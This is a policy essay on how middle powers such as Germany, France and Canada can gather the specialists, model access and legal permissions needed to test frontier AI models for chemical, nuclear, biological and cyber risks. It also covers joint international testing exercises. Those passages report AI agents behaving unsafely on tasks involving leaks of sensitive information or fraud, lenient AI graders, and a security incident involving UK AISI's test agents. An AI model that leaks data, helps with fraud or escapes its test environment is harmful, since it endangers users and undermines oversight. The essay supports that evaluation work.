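Each shortage needs a different remedy. Training someone to understand chemical weapons takes years, while lending an existing expert to an AI institute might take two ministries a few months of negotiation, mostly about secrecy and who pays. Neither helps if the developer or the US government withholds the model. A government that misjudges its problem can spend a lot of money and get no closer to an assessment. For example, it might recruit a dozen virologists when its army already employs several and the obstacle is that the institute's staff lack the clearance to talk to them.

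The clearest shortage of specialists is in nuclear weapon design. Most middle powers have none and could not train any without alarming their neighbours. A state may also have specialists whom its AI institute has no way to reach, which is harder to notice. AI institutes tend to start in ministries for science, industry or digital affairs, while weapons specialists work for defence ministries, so the two may never meet even if both do their jobs well. The American TRAINS taskforce exists largely to prevent this.

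Countries can lose access to a model at short notice. During the export-control dispute of June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Mythos, and the company took the model offline, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Washington lifted the ban at the end of the month. Until then, even a country with superb hackers in its AI institute could not use them to test Mythos.

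It can be hard to tell from outside whether a state lacks access to models or people to test them. By 10 September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had begun testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Benin Web TV's *IA : l'ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which cites Reuters. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, drawing on the German government's answers to parliament, reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had run no tests of its own by late October. It gives no reason. Anthropic may have refused access, the BSI may not have asked for it, or the BSI may have had no one free to run the tests.

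An institute can find out what expertise it has by fully assessing a model that anyone can download. If it cannot find a chemist to check the answer key for that assessment, access to Mythos will not solve its problem. Some middle powers also have their own AI developers. The Canadian institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian company, and France's Mistral publishes many of its models for download. Models from these companies are useful for practice, but the most capable ones come from elsewhere. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* describes EU countries as dependent on American and Chinese technology for as long as Europe builds no frontier models of its own.

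### Ten countries compared

Of the ten countries below, only France and India have nuclear weapons. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists AI institutes in seven of the ten (Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore), and Germany's is the eighth. The laboratory column is based mainly on the OPCW's March 2026 list, so it shows skill in identifying chemical weapons but not necessarily knowledge of biological ones.

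"Not checked" leaves a question open. It does not mean that a country lacks the capability, or that no public source describes it.

| Country | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological defence laboratory | Offensive cyber agency | AI institute | Published link between institute and defence scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No | Yes, but not OPCW-designated | Yes, the Communications Security Establishment | Yes | Signals agency aims to work with the institute; link to defence scientists not checked |
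| France | Yes | OPCW-designated laboratory | Not checked | Yes | Cyber agency answers to the defence secretariat; link to weapons scientists not checked |
| Germany | No | OPCW-designated laboratory | Not checked | Yes | Neither founding agency is a defence body; other links not checked |
| Japan | No | OPCW-designated laboratory, apparently suspended | Not checked | Yes | Not checked |
| South Korea | No | Two OPCW-designated laboratories, at least one run by defence | Not checked | Yes | Not checked |
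| India | Yes | Two OPCW-designated laboratories, one apparently suspended | Not checked | Yes | Not checked |
| Australia | No | OPCW-designated laboratory | Signals agency in the Five Eyes alliance; offensive role not checked | Yes | Not checked |
| Singapore | No | OPCW-designated laboratory in its defence research organisation | Not checked | Yes | Not checked |
| Switzerland | No | OPCW-designated laboratory | Not checked | Not a founder of the international network; otherwise not checked | Not checked |
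| United Arab Emirates | No | Not OPCW-designated; otherwise not checked | Not checked | Not a founder of the international network; otherwise not checked | Not checked |

Eight of the ten countries have an AI institute, and eight have a designated chemical laboratory. All except Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have both. These seven probably have at least some of the right people for chemical weapons, and their institutes' first task is to reach them. Governments may have good reasons to keep arrangements with these experts quiet. Even the UK, which has announced its institute's work with defence scientists, has not published the terms.

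### Germany

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI institute. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) note that this was more than two years after Germany endorsed an international statement in Seoul supporting such bodies. The institute, AISI Deutschland, opened in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a virtual body that draws on the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur).

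According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the BSI covers security, or protecting AI systems and their data from attack and misuse, while the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety, or unintended errors such as a medical AI overlooking a tumour. A chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent fits neither description well. It would presumably count as misuse and go to the BSI, whose expertise is in computers.

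The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity. According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the institute is also increasingly looking at loss of control over powerful systems. The government has promised a second phase with a broader remit but has not fully defined it. Outside proposals cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Pralle and colleagues compare these proposals to the UK institute's focus.

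Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment and healthcare as well, while the industry association Bitkom wants it to concentrate on threats to national security and technological sovereignty. The broader remit would leave the institute less time for weapons unless its budget also grew. Pralle and colleagues suggest that it should cover specialised models, such as genome-trained models that could help design dangerous pathogens. Testing these would require biologists, and neither founding agency is an obvious place to find them.

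Germany's shortages seem to differ by field. The institute has cyber specialists, but they had not tested Mythos. A designated laboratory has chemists, but the institute has no settled mandate to use them. Germany also has no nuclear weapons programme to borrow designers from.

The choice of founding agencies may also make models harder to obtain. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes itself as the central coordinator of Germany's enforcement of the EU AI Act and the supervisor for products that had no regulator before. Developers may worry about what happens to information they share voluntarily. Pralle and colleagues explain that the agency could use it to ask the European Commission to act against a developer. They suggest giving the two agencies only general findings that don't identify any company. This would be difficult while the agencies' own staff do the institute's work.

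Wählisch has the opposite concern, that even impressive research may change nothing if the institute finds a serious threat and no authority has to respond. Germany could address both concerns by agreeing with developers in advance on a short list of findings the institute must report, and to whom. Developers would then know the risk they were taking, although some might still refuse.

Pralle and colleagues conclude that until the institute has built its own capacity, Germany will depend substantially on what partner institutes abroad choose to share.

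### France

France employs people who could judge whether a model has described a nuclear weapon correctly, but they do not work for the organisations that make up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). INESIA is not a separate legal entity. Wählisch describes it as four existing organisations, which are the cyber agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government unit for digital regulation.

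ANSSI connects INESIA to the defence establishment. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which prepares the president's defence councils on matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that President Macron devoted an entire council to AI in October 2026, and that the prime minister, the armed forces minister and the chief of the defence staff were due to attend.

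People at that level could tell nuclear weapons scientists to help INESIA. But the announced agenda covered the risk to public bodies and companies, and France's national and European priorities, which are quite different from testing a model's knowledge of weapon design.

If the scientists did help, they could write classified questions without asking Washington for nuclear secrets. They could then test a downloadable model on a French government computer, so the questions would never leave the building. Mistral's models would be an obvious place to start. The company came last of nine in a ranking of how developers manage AI risks, though it told AFP that the method penalises downloadable models. Testing a closed American model would be harder because its developer would have to install it on a secure French system, and the US government might object.

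France also needs people who know how to test AI. ANSSI was in heavy demand to examine AI systems when it sought a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations in August 2026, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). This seems sensible, because an expert in defending networks may have little experience of getting the best performance out of a language model. Inria has launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This research can improve testing methods, but it does not give INESIA access to weapons scientists.

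France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to cooperate more closely on evaluating advanced models. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* lists INESIA, the SGDSN and the German institute among those involved, but says their declaration gives no details of projects or funding.

### Canada

Canada's AI Safety Institute is in the industry ministry, while the country's weapons and cyber specialists work elsewhere. The government created the institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing note for the responsible minister, the institute works through CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics, and the National Research Council, which runs projects for the government.

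Very little of the work in the briefing note concerns weapons. The academic grants cover topics such as misinformation, synthetic content in the justice system and dialect bias. The National Research Council's 13 projects include work on deepfakes, robots, autonomous agents and new benchmarks. The note lists no defence or signals intelligence body as a partner. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute describes its purpose as helping governments understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. That mandate is probably broad enough to include weapons-related tests, if the institute had the people to run them.

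Some of those people work at Defence Research and Development Canada, which studies protection against chemical and biological weapons. Others work at the country's signals agency, Communications Security Establishment Canada, which has a legal mandate for active cyber operations, belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and has its own supercomputers and classified computing environment. One aim of the agency's AI strategy is to engage with the Canadian institute and others that are building capacity to test models.

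The strategy states this as an intention and does not describe a working arrangement. But the two organisations could begin with work that involves no secrets. The signals agency has already released the code for UMAP, a method for finding patterns in complex data that it developed to analyse malware. People have downloaded the code more than 40 million times. The agency's staff could help the institute build a cyber range or review a threat model, and leave the classified questions for later.

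A cyber attack has since brought the institute closer to this field. On 3 December 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million for its research on cyber defence. Days earlier, the government had disclosed an attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. According to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), the money is for understanding AI-enabled attacks, detecting threats earlier and securing AI agents. The C$2 million is about a fifth of the institute's average annual budget. Solomon did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the signals agency also needed more money.

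The institute can also seek help abroad, since the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. But Canada already has much of the expertise at home, and its departments would probably find it easier to reach an agreement with each other than with a foreign government.

### What it takes to build expertise at home

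Germany's debate over an AI institute has covered funding and staffing in unusual detail. Most proposed budgets range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to the UK institute's £66 million. Canada's institute averages C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the German proposals.

Money is of limited use if the rules prevent an institute from offering competitive pay. German law generally stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. One payroll company reports that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. The government would appoint the director and could still issue instructions.

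Their model is SPRIND, a federal company that funds high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND exceed the usual pay limits on its own authority when it has compelling reasons. It can also manage 30% of its annual federal allocation more freely, including by carrying money into the next year. For an institute receiving €60 million a year, that would be €18 million. This flexibility would help if, for example, a laboratory trial started late in one year and finished in the next, or a new AI model suddenly made the planned tests obsolete.

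Even if the institute became a company, parliament would have to grant it these freedoms, as it did for SPRIND. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public body could get similar freedoms. In July 2026 the government said it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal form. The budget does not make the government's plans much clearer. In November the news site netzpolitik.org reported, in *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, that only three of more than 80 budget lines for the digital ministry's field clearly referred to AI.

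Higher pay would mainly help an institute recruit AI engineers, whom companies also want to hire. A chemist in a defence laboratory gets fewer offers from companies and may not want to leave a secure career for a new organisation. The institute could borrow the chemist for a few weeks at a time. The chemist would keep their job and security clearance, and would bring an understanding of AI models back to the laboratory.

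Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for a law that would relax the pay rules and, in the medium term, open access to classified information. An institute could do useful biology and cyber work before then but could not discuss secret threat intelligence with a defence ministry. The first people vetted should include at least one AI engineer, so that the weapons specialists have someone to work with.

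Bitkom also wants the institute to have secure infrastructure, according to The Decoder. This is expensive, and even Canada's signals agency expects the computing power for modern AI to become harder to buy and maintain. A small institute could instead use a signals agency's or defence laboratory's computers for the few tests that involve secrets, and run everything else on ordinary machines. The host would have to set aside computing time and staff, which it may be reluctant to do during a crisis of its own.

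Germany has also spent time deciding where to put the institute. Munich, Saarbrücken, Dresden and Darmstadt all had supporters, and the state of Saarland offered to cover the rent for a while. The government chose Berlin for the first phase but has not decided where the second will be. Pralle and colleagues favour staying in Berlin because the institute will often need to brief ministries, sometimes on classified matters. Until the government decides, it may be harder to recruit people who would have to move their families.

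Delays in hiring matter because models keep improving. The UK institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if an institute takes 18 months to hire and vet a team, those tasks will be about 14 times as long by the time it finishes (2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14). Tests that looked difficult when the government approved the budget could be too easy when the team runs them. dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) quotes Franziska Weindauer, head of the TÜV AI Lab, as saying that Germany must clarify the structure of its institute as soon as possible and that the institute's success depends on attracting the right people.

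Starting with existing agencies, as France and Germany have done, avoids some of this delay. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes a German proposal to make this approach permanent. The institute would serve as an umbrella organisation linking researchers, industry, AI developers and public authorities, including the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. To assess dangerous capabilities, it would also need links to the defence laboratories, with named contacts who are permitted to answer its questions.

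## Legal limits on sharing secrets across borders

An AI institute that cannot find the right specialist at home can ask an ally, but the law may prevent the ally's specialist from answering. The institutes have signed agreements with one another, but these do not override secrecy laws. The United States has a separate and much stricter law for nuclear weapons secrets, and its export controls can apply even to unclassified answers.

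### What the institutes' own agreements allow

Australia and Canada share intelligence with each other and with the US, the UK and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance, but their AI institutes cannot use their own agreement to exchange secrets. Paragraph 5.1 of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) "does not authorise the sharing of classified, sensitive or protected information" that has a security classification. Both countries use "Protected" as a formal marking for material well below top secret, so the exclusion covers much more than weapon designs.

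The paragraph does not stop the two governments from sharing secrets by other means, and paragraph 5.3 allows separate arrangements. The signatories are industry departments, which probably hold few weapons secrets. The defence and intelligence agencies that do hold them can use Five Eyes channels.

The memorandum is a framework for the two countries to exchange methods, tools and staff. It creates no legal obligations and transfers no money between them. Under paragraph 6.2, an institute that wants to show its partner's confidential material to a third party only has to try to give reasonable notice. That may be enough for an unpublished testing method, but an intelligence agency would expect to be able to veto the disclosure.

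Most of the UK's agreements are of this kind. It signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists information on AI capabilities and risks, best practice in testing, and joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds possible staff exchanges and emphasises cyber attacks. Neither account mentions classified information.

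The June 2026 *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, as published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, doesn't mention it either. The statement says the two countries will share best practice on evaluation, including what advanced AI means for cybersecurity, and exchange knowledge and expertise.

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information across all their activities, but only in line with national laws and contracts, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). An institute that tests an unreleased model may have promised the developer confidentiality by contract. A British tester might then need the developer's consent to show an American colleague a result, even if it contains no government secrets.

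Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence* promised secondments, shared computing power and, for joint research, part of the British institute's priority access to a national computing resource. The two governments renewed their partnership in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office says they will improve information-sharing, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Germany, Japan and South Korea are outside the Five Eyes alliance and cannot use these channels. It is unclear whether the reports will include secret test questions or only warnings about threats.

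Two of Britain's other agreements mention security cooperation alongside AI testing. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British institute and AI Norway are to share best practice, while the two countries' national cybersecurity agencies, which already work with classified information, handle the cyber side. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* provides for the AI institutes to cooperate on the science of evaluation. Separate paragraphs commit the governments to work together on biological threats and cyber resilience, but do not connect this work to AI testing. Neither document is legally binding. South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with Canada's in July (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*).

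### Who controls a shared secret

Before two governments exchange secrets, they usually sign a general security-of-information agreement. Each promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, to show them only to people with a clearance and a need to know, and to use them only for the agreed purpose. The US has such agreements with many allies, including a 2007 agreement with Japan.

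These agreements allow sharing but do not require it. American officials must still approve each release. For classified military information, the US national disclosure policy requires them to find, among other things, that the release will benefit the United States.

Germany and the US are also parties to NATO's 1997 Agreement for the Security of Information. Under Article 1, members must keep a document's original classification and may not disclose the document outside NATO without the originator's consent. The agreement covers secrets shared between members only if the exchange supports a NATO programme, project or contract. A one-off question about a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify, though a NATO project on testing AI models might.

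The need for the originating state's consent before sharing its secrets is called originator control. Suppose Dstl writes a chemical test question that draws on an American intelligence report. Dstl cannot show the question to a German tester until the US agrees, even if a British chemist wrote every word. Each additional contributing state can also refuse. If three states contributed and each would agree 80% of the time, independently of the others, the German tester would see the question only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

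Originator control also applies to what the German learns. A verdict that reveals an American secret is also secret, and the United States still controls it after it reaches Berlin. The German institute might know that a model is dangerous but need American consent to warn the EU's AI Office or the developer's uncleared engineers. This frustrates testers, but states would probably share much less without originator control, because one careless recipient could expose an informant.

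### Nuclear weapon secrets

Most American secrets are classified under an executive order, which a president can change, but an Act of Congress, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs Restricted Data. Section 11(y) of the Act defines Restricted Data to include information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and about the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, unless it has been declassified. The United States cannot share Restricted Data under a general security agreement alone.

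Section 144 sets out what the government may share with other countries. Part (a) covers civilian subjects such as reactors and excludes weapon design. Part (b) covers what an ally or a defence alliance needs for defence planning, training, evaluating the nuclear capabilities of potential enemies, and developing compatible delivery systems. Part (c) allows exchanges on weapon design, but only to improve the weapons of a nation that has already made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Part (d), which Congress added in the 1990s, covers purposes such as accounting for nuclear material and verifying treaties.

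Each of these also requires a formal agreement under section 123. An agreement for sharing under parts (b), (c) or (d) must go before Congress for 60 days of continuous session, during which Congress can block it by joint resolution.

Section 144 does not mention AI testing. For an ally without nuclear weapons, the closest match is probably the evaluation of enemies in part (b), but that covers how enemies might use nuclear weapons, while an AI institute wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone design one. A government lawyer might try to stretch the wording, but it would be safer for Congress to add AI testing to the list.

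Britain qualifies for exchanges on weapon design because it has its own nuclear weapons. Under Article II of the 1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement, each country gives the other classified information that the sender considers necessary to improve the recipient's weapon design, development and manufacture. Because the article is about improving weapons, even British and American scientists might want their lawyers to confirm that it also covers assessing a chatbot's answers.

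Article VII restricts what Britain and the United States may pass to other countries. A German tester who asks Britain for help may therefore still have to wait for American approval. After more than sixty years of exchanges, British weapons scientists would probably struggle to separate their own findings from what the Americans told them.

NATO's 1964 agreement on atomic information is narrower than the US–UK arrangement. It covers the four purposes in part (b) but not the exchange of weapon design information. A 1959 agreement between the US and Germany also covers defence planning and similar purposes. Germany can therefore receive some American nuclear secrets, but it receives them as a military ally, and its AI institute is in the civilian part of government.

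The Non-Proliferation Treaty adds a limit that neither the American president nor Congress can waive. Under Article I, the recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to help states without nuclear weapons "in any way" to make or acquire them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek or receive help in making them. The treaty does not mention information or AI.

A scientist who explains why a chatbot's answer is wrong teaches the recipient something about weapon design, whatever the purpose. A lawyer could still argue that checking the answer to prevent proliferation is the opposite of assistance. I expect most governments to avoid testing this argument, because they could lose a great deal and would learn only how one model scored.

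Even a yes or no answer can help another state's nuclear programme. Richard Ullman reported in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 that American officials had secretly assisted France's programme in the 1970s by listening to French scientists describe their plans and telling them whether they were on the right track. The US Department of Energy's classification rules, in part 1045 of its regulations, address a similar risk by barring people with access to classified nuclear information from confirming its accuracy when it appears in public.

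### Export controls on questions and answers

Bloomfield and colleagues explain that two sets of American export rules can apply to biological testing. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished information on how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, including agents designed or modified for use as weapons.

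Under both, showing controlled information to a foreigner inside the US counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An American tester in San Francisco who shows a controlled answer to a British colleague has exported it to the UK. This could make staff exchanges between institutes awkward, because a visiting scientist might need a licence to read the results of a test she helped to design.

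The rules exempt published information and general scientific principles, but not a company's confidential test results. As with nuclear secrets, a model may also combine public facts into something the rules control, so testers may not know whether they need a licence until they have read the model's answer.

Germany belongs to the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. This helps German testers because some biological information controlled under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can go to member countries without a licence. For other countries, an exception covers government bodies that work with the US or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation, provided the information is for official use.

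The ITAR are stricter and require State Department authorisation for almost any transfer of controlled data to a foreigner. Canada, Britain and Australia have some exemptions, but these do not cover biological agents.

An authorisation under either set of rules can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their tests in weeks. A single assessment might need several authorisations if a Canadian writes the prompts and a British company employee reviews them. However, both departments can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named recipients, so an institute could apply for one before it has any questions to ask.

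Americans also face uncertainty about whether the law allows some safety tests. The EAR forbid them to provide services, anywhere in the world, that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this should not apply to safety testing, but without official guidance a cautious scientist might refuse to try to elicit a model's most dangerous answers. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for all CBRN risks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exemption for approved organisations, possibly limited to screened staff from low-risk countries.

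They also see a benefit in the current rules, which give developers a reason to find out what controlled information their models can provide. If a public model gives such information to foreign users, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export.

The model can also be subject to export controls. The US government's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also covered the company's foreign employees, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5*. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds for the order. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other is a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

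Mayer Brown says the government's approach is novel both in treating a model as a controlled item and in treating remote access to it as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software over the internet is generally not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

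On 26 June, the government exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos ban, and it lifted the ban a few days later. The courts may therefore never decide whether the ban was legal, and a foreign institute cannot be sure it won't face another.

### When no law stands in the way

The request that kept new American models from British testers in September 2026 appears to have had no legal force. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before allies received the models. This is reasonable if a model can break into those systems, but allies have vulnerable systems too.

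The official called the practice a policy and did not cite a law. The British institute had still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so a developer's cooperation can be valuable even when the US government is cautious.

The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal required no change in law, whereas even a president eager to help could not have got a new nuclear agreement through Congress in the same few weeks under the normal procedure.

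Outsiders often find it difficult to tell whether the law prevents officials from sharing secrets or the officials are unwilling to share them. Unwilling officials can cite a licence requirement or delay the application. An institute that receives a refusal should ask which rule requires it. If nobody can name one, ministers may be able to settle the matter by phone.

### A German question in each field

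Suppose a tester at the German institute has four answers from an American model, one in each field, and nobody in Berlin can judge them. She asks a US national laboratory to check them. Before sending anything, she has to consider European law, because EU Regulation 2021/821 treats emailing controlled technology abroad as an export. A general authorisation covers many exports to the US, but not the most sensitive items.

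The biological answer describes how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If everything in it and in the laboratory's reply is already published, American export controls do not apply. If the reply contains unpublished information under the EAR, the laboratory may be able to send it to Germany without a licence because Germany is in the Australia Group. If the answer concerns an agent modified for use as a weapon, the ITAR probably apply, and the laboratory may need a month or more to get permission. A national laboratory may face fewer restrictions than a company because both sets of rules exempt some official government activities.

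If the laboratory's biologist knows from a secret biodefence project that the answer is wrong, sharing that knowledge requires a licence, a clearance for the tester, a security agreement between the two governments that covers the exchange, and consent from the agency that owns the secret. The law permits this exchange, but officials may decide that a single German test doesn't justify the work.

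The chemical answer concerns a nerve agent. Nerve agents are in Category XIV of the US Munitions List, so the ITAR covers unpublished details about making them. The more lenient EAR usually covers information on ordinary industrial chemicals that could be misused as ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping anyone to make chemical weapons, but Article X gives its members the right to exchange information on protection against them. Export controls slow the exchange of production details, so the tester may get a quicker reply from Germany's own OPCW-designated laboratory, at least on the basic chemistry.

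The nuclear answer describes part of a weapon design. Section 144(c) does not allow the laboratory to discuss Restricted Data on weapon design with the tester, because Germany has made no progress towards nuclear weapons and has promised not to acquire them. It repeated that promise in Article 3 of the 1990 treaty that settled the terms of reunification. The 1959 agreement with Germany does not provide for this kind of test either. The laboratory's staff should not even tell the tester whether the answer is right.

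She would be more likely to get an answer to a question about protecting a reactor from thieves, because much of that knowledge is outside the Restricted Data category. Help with enrichment is harder to get, because even unclassified help with the technology generally needs specific permission from the Department of Energy under part 810 of its regulations, including for close allies. She would also need American consent to use the indicator list that the NNSA shared with Anthropic.

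If an AI model answers a cyber question with a program meant to break into a server, the tester can run it on an isolated machine to see whether it works, so she may not need to ask anyone. Advice on why the program failed could fall under the US Export Administration Regulations, which control some technology for developing intrusion software. However, the regulations exclude information exchanged to disclose or repair a vulnerability, and a licence exception for cybersecurity items covers many other transfers to countries such as Germany.

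Secrecy law becomes relevant only if a German official assessing a program wants to know whether it resembles one the NSA already uses, or whether it would work against a network the agency has been watching. The NSA could legally tell her if she had clearance and a suitable security agreement were in place. It would probably prefer not to, because an answer would reveal which vulnerabilities it knows about and which networks it can see.

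## Sharing tests and findings without the secrets behind them

An agency that won't tell an ally which vulnerabilities it knows about may still help in ways that reveal less. It can release its testing software, join an exercise, share test questions with the secret parts removed, lend a specialist, or run a test itself and report only the result. These options differ in how much the ally learns and how much it must take on trust.

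### Software and guidance that anyone can use

The UK institute gives away much of its software. One of these free programs, Inspect, runs test questions on a model, scores the answers and logs what the model did. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Other government bodies also use Inspect, and AISI has helped the American institute adopt the tools that isolate AI agents during a test.

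The playbook, published in June 2026, covers the rest of what a testing institute needs. It explains how to match containment to the danger of a test, record and pay for calls to AI companies' models, set up researchers' machines and data, and run the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer. AISI suggests that other organisations could use it as a plan for "building their own AISI".

An institute that adopts this software takes little on trust, because its engineers can read the code and repeat a published result to check that it works. But the software contains no secret questions, so a state without weapons chemists still has nobody to write a chemical weapons test. Engineers can also set it up badly. In October UK AISI reported that it was still making its test environment more secure after the July incident with its own agents.

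The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised in April 2026 that guidance on testing models would be published in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced its publication on 23 July, after a meeting in Seoul of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network of AI institutes took this name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

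The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how to choose an existing test, tell whether it has become too easy, draw out a model's best performance, and check an automated grader against human judgement. It doesn't cover building tests, interpreting results, or running uplift studies and tests that need expert judgement, which is the work that most requires weapons specialists. The guidance can help an institute run a public biology test properly, but it doesn't help the institute decide whether the score is alarming.

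A companion post by France's INESIA may be more useful to a small institute. It advises testers to first identify the decision a result would inform, then start with tests that need few resources and go deeper only if those find something.

### What the joint exercises tested

The network's members have run three joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested one model on two platforms, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to learn how differences in method affect results. The members later concluded from these early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

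The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It was presented in Paris in February 2025 in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

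UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine members as participants in the third exercise, on AI agents. The United States is the only member missing from both lists, although Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten participating countries.

One part of the third exercise, led by Singapore, gave two agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, and the best result in any language was about 57%. In an earlier exercise, models that only had to hold a conversation had reached about 99%. The members warn that this comparison is only rough because the two exercises used different models and topics.

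Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and their grades differed from those of human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages they were too lenient. If a 23% disagreement came entirely from leniency, an agent that behaved safely in 40% of tasks would appear safe in 63%. An institute that used such a grader without human checks could badly overestimate an agent's safety.

In the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on two public sets of hacking challenges, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The members cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models, and it doesn't seem to have, since UK AISI later found that newer models score higher with larger budgets. A longer-lasting lesson came from faults in the test machines, which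 the models ran into on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those failures may have been due to the test setup rather than the models.

None of the three exercises seems to have included a CBRN test. The cyber part came closest to testing dangerous capabilities, and it used public challenges that needed no secrets. There may not have been a fourth exercise. UK AISI's list of its work up to late October 2026 doesn't include one, though it also omits the first two. But in July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

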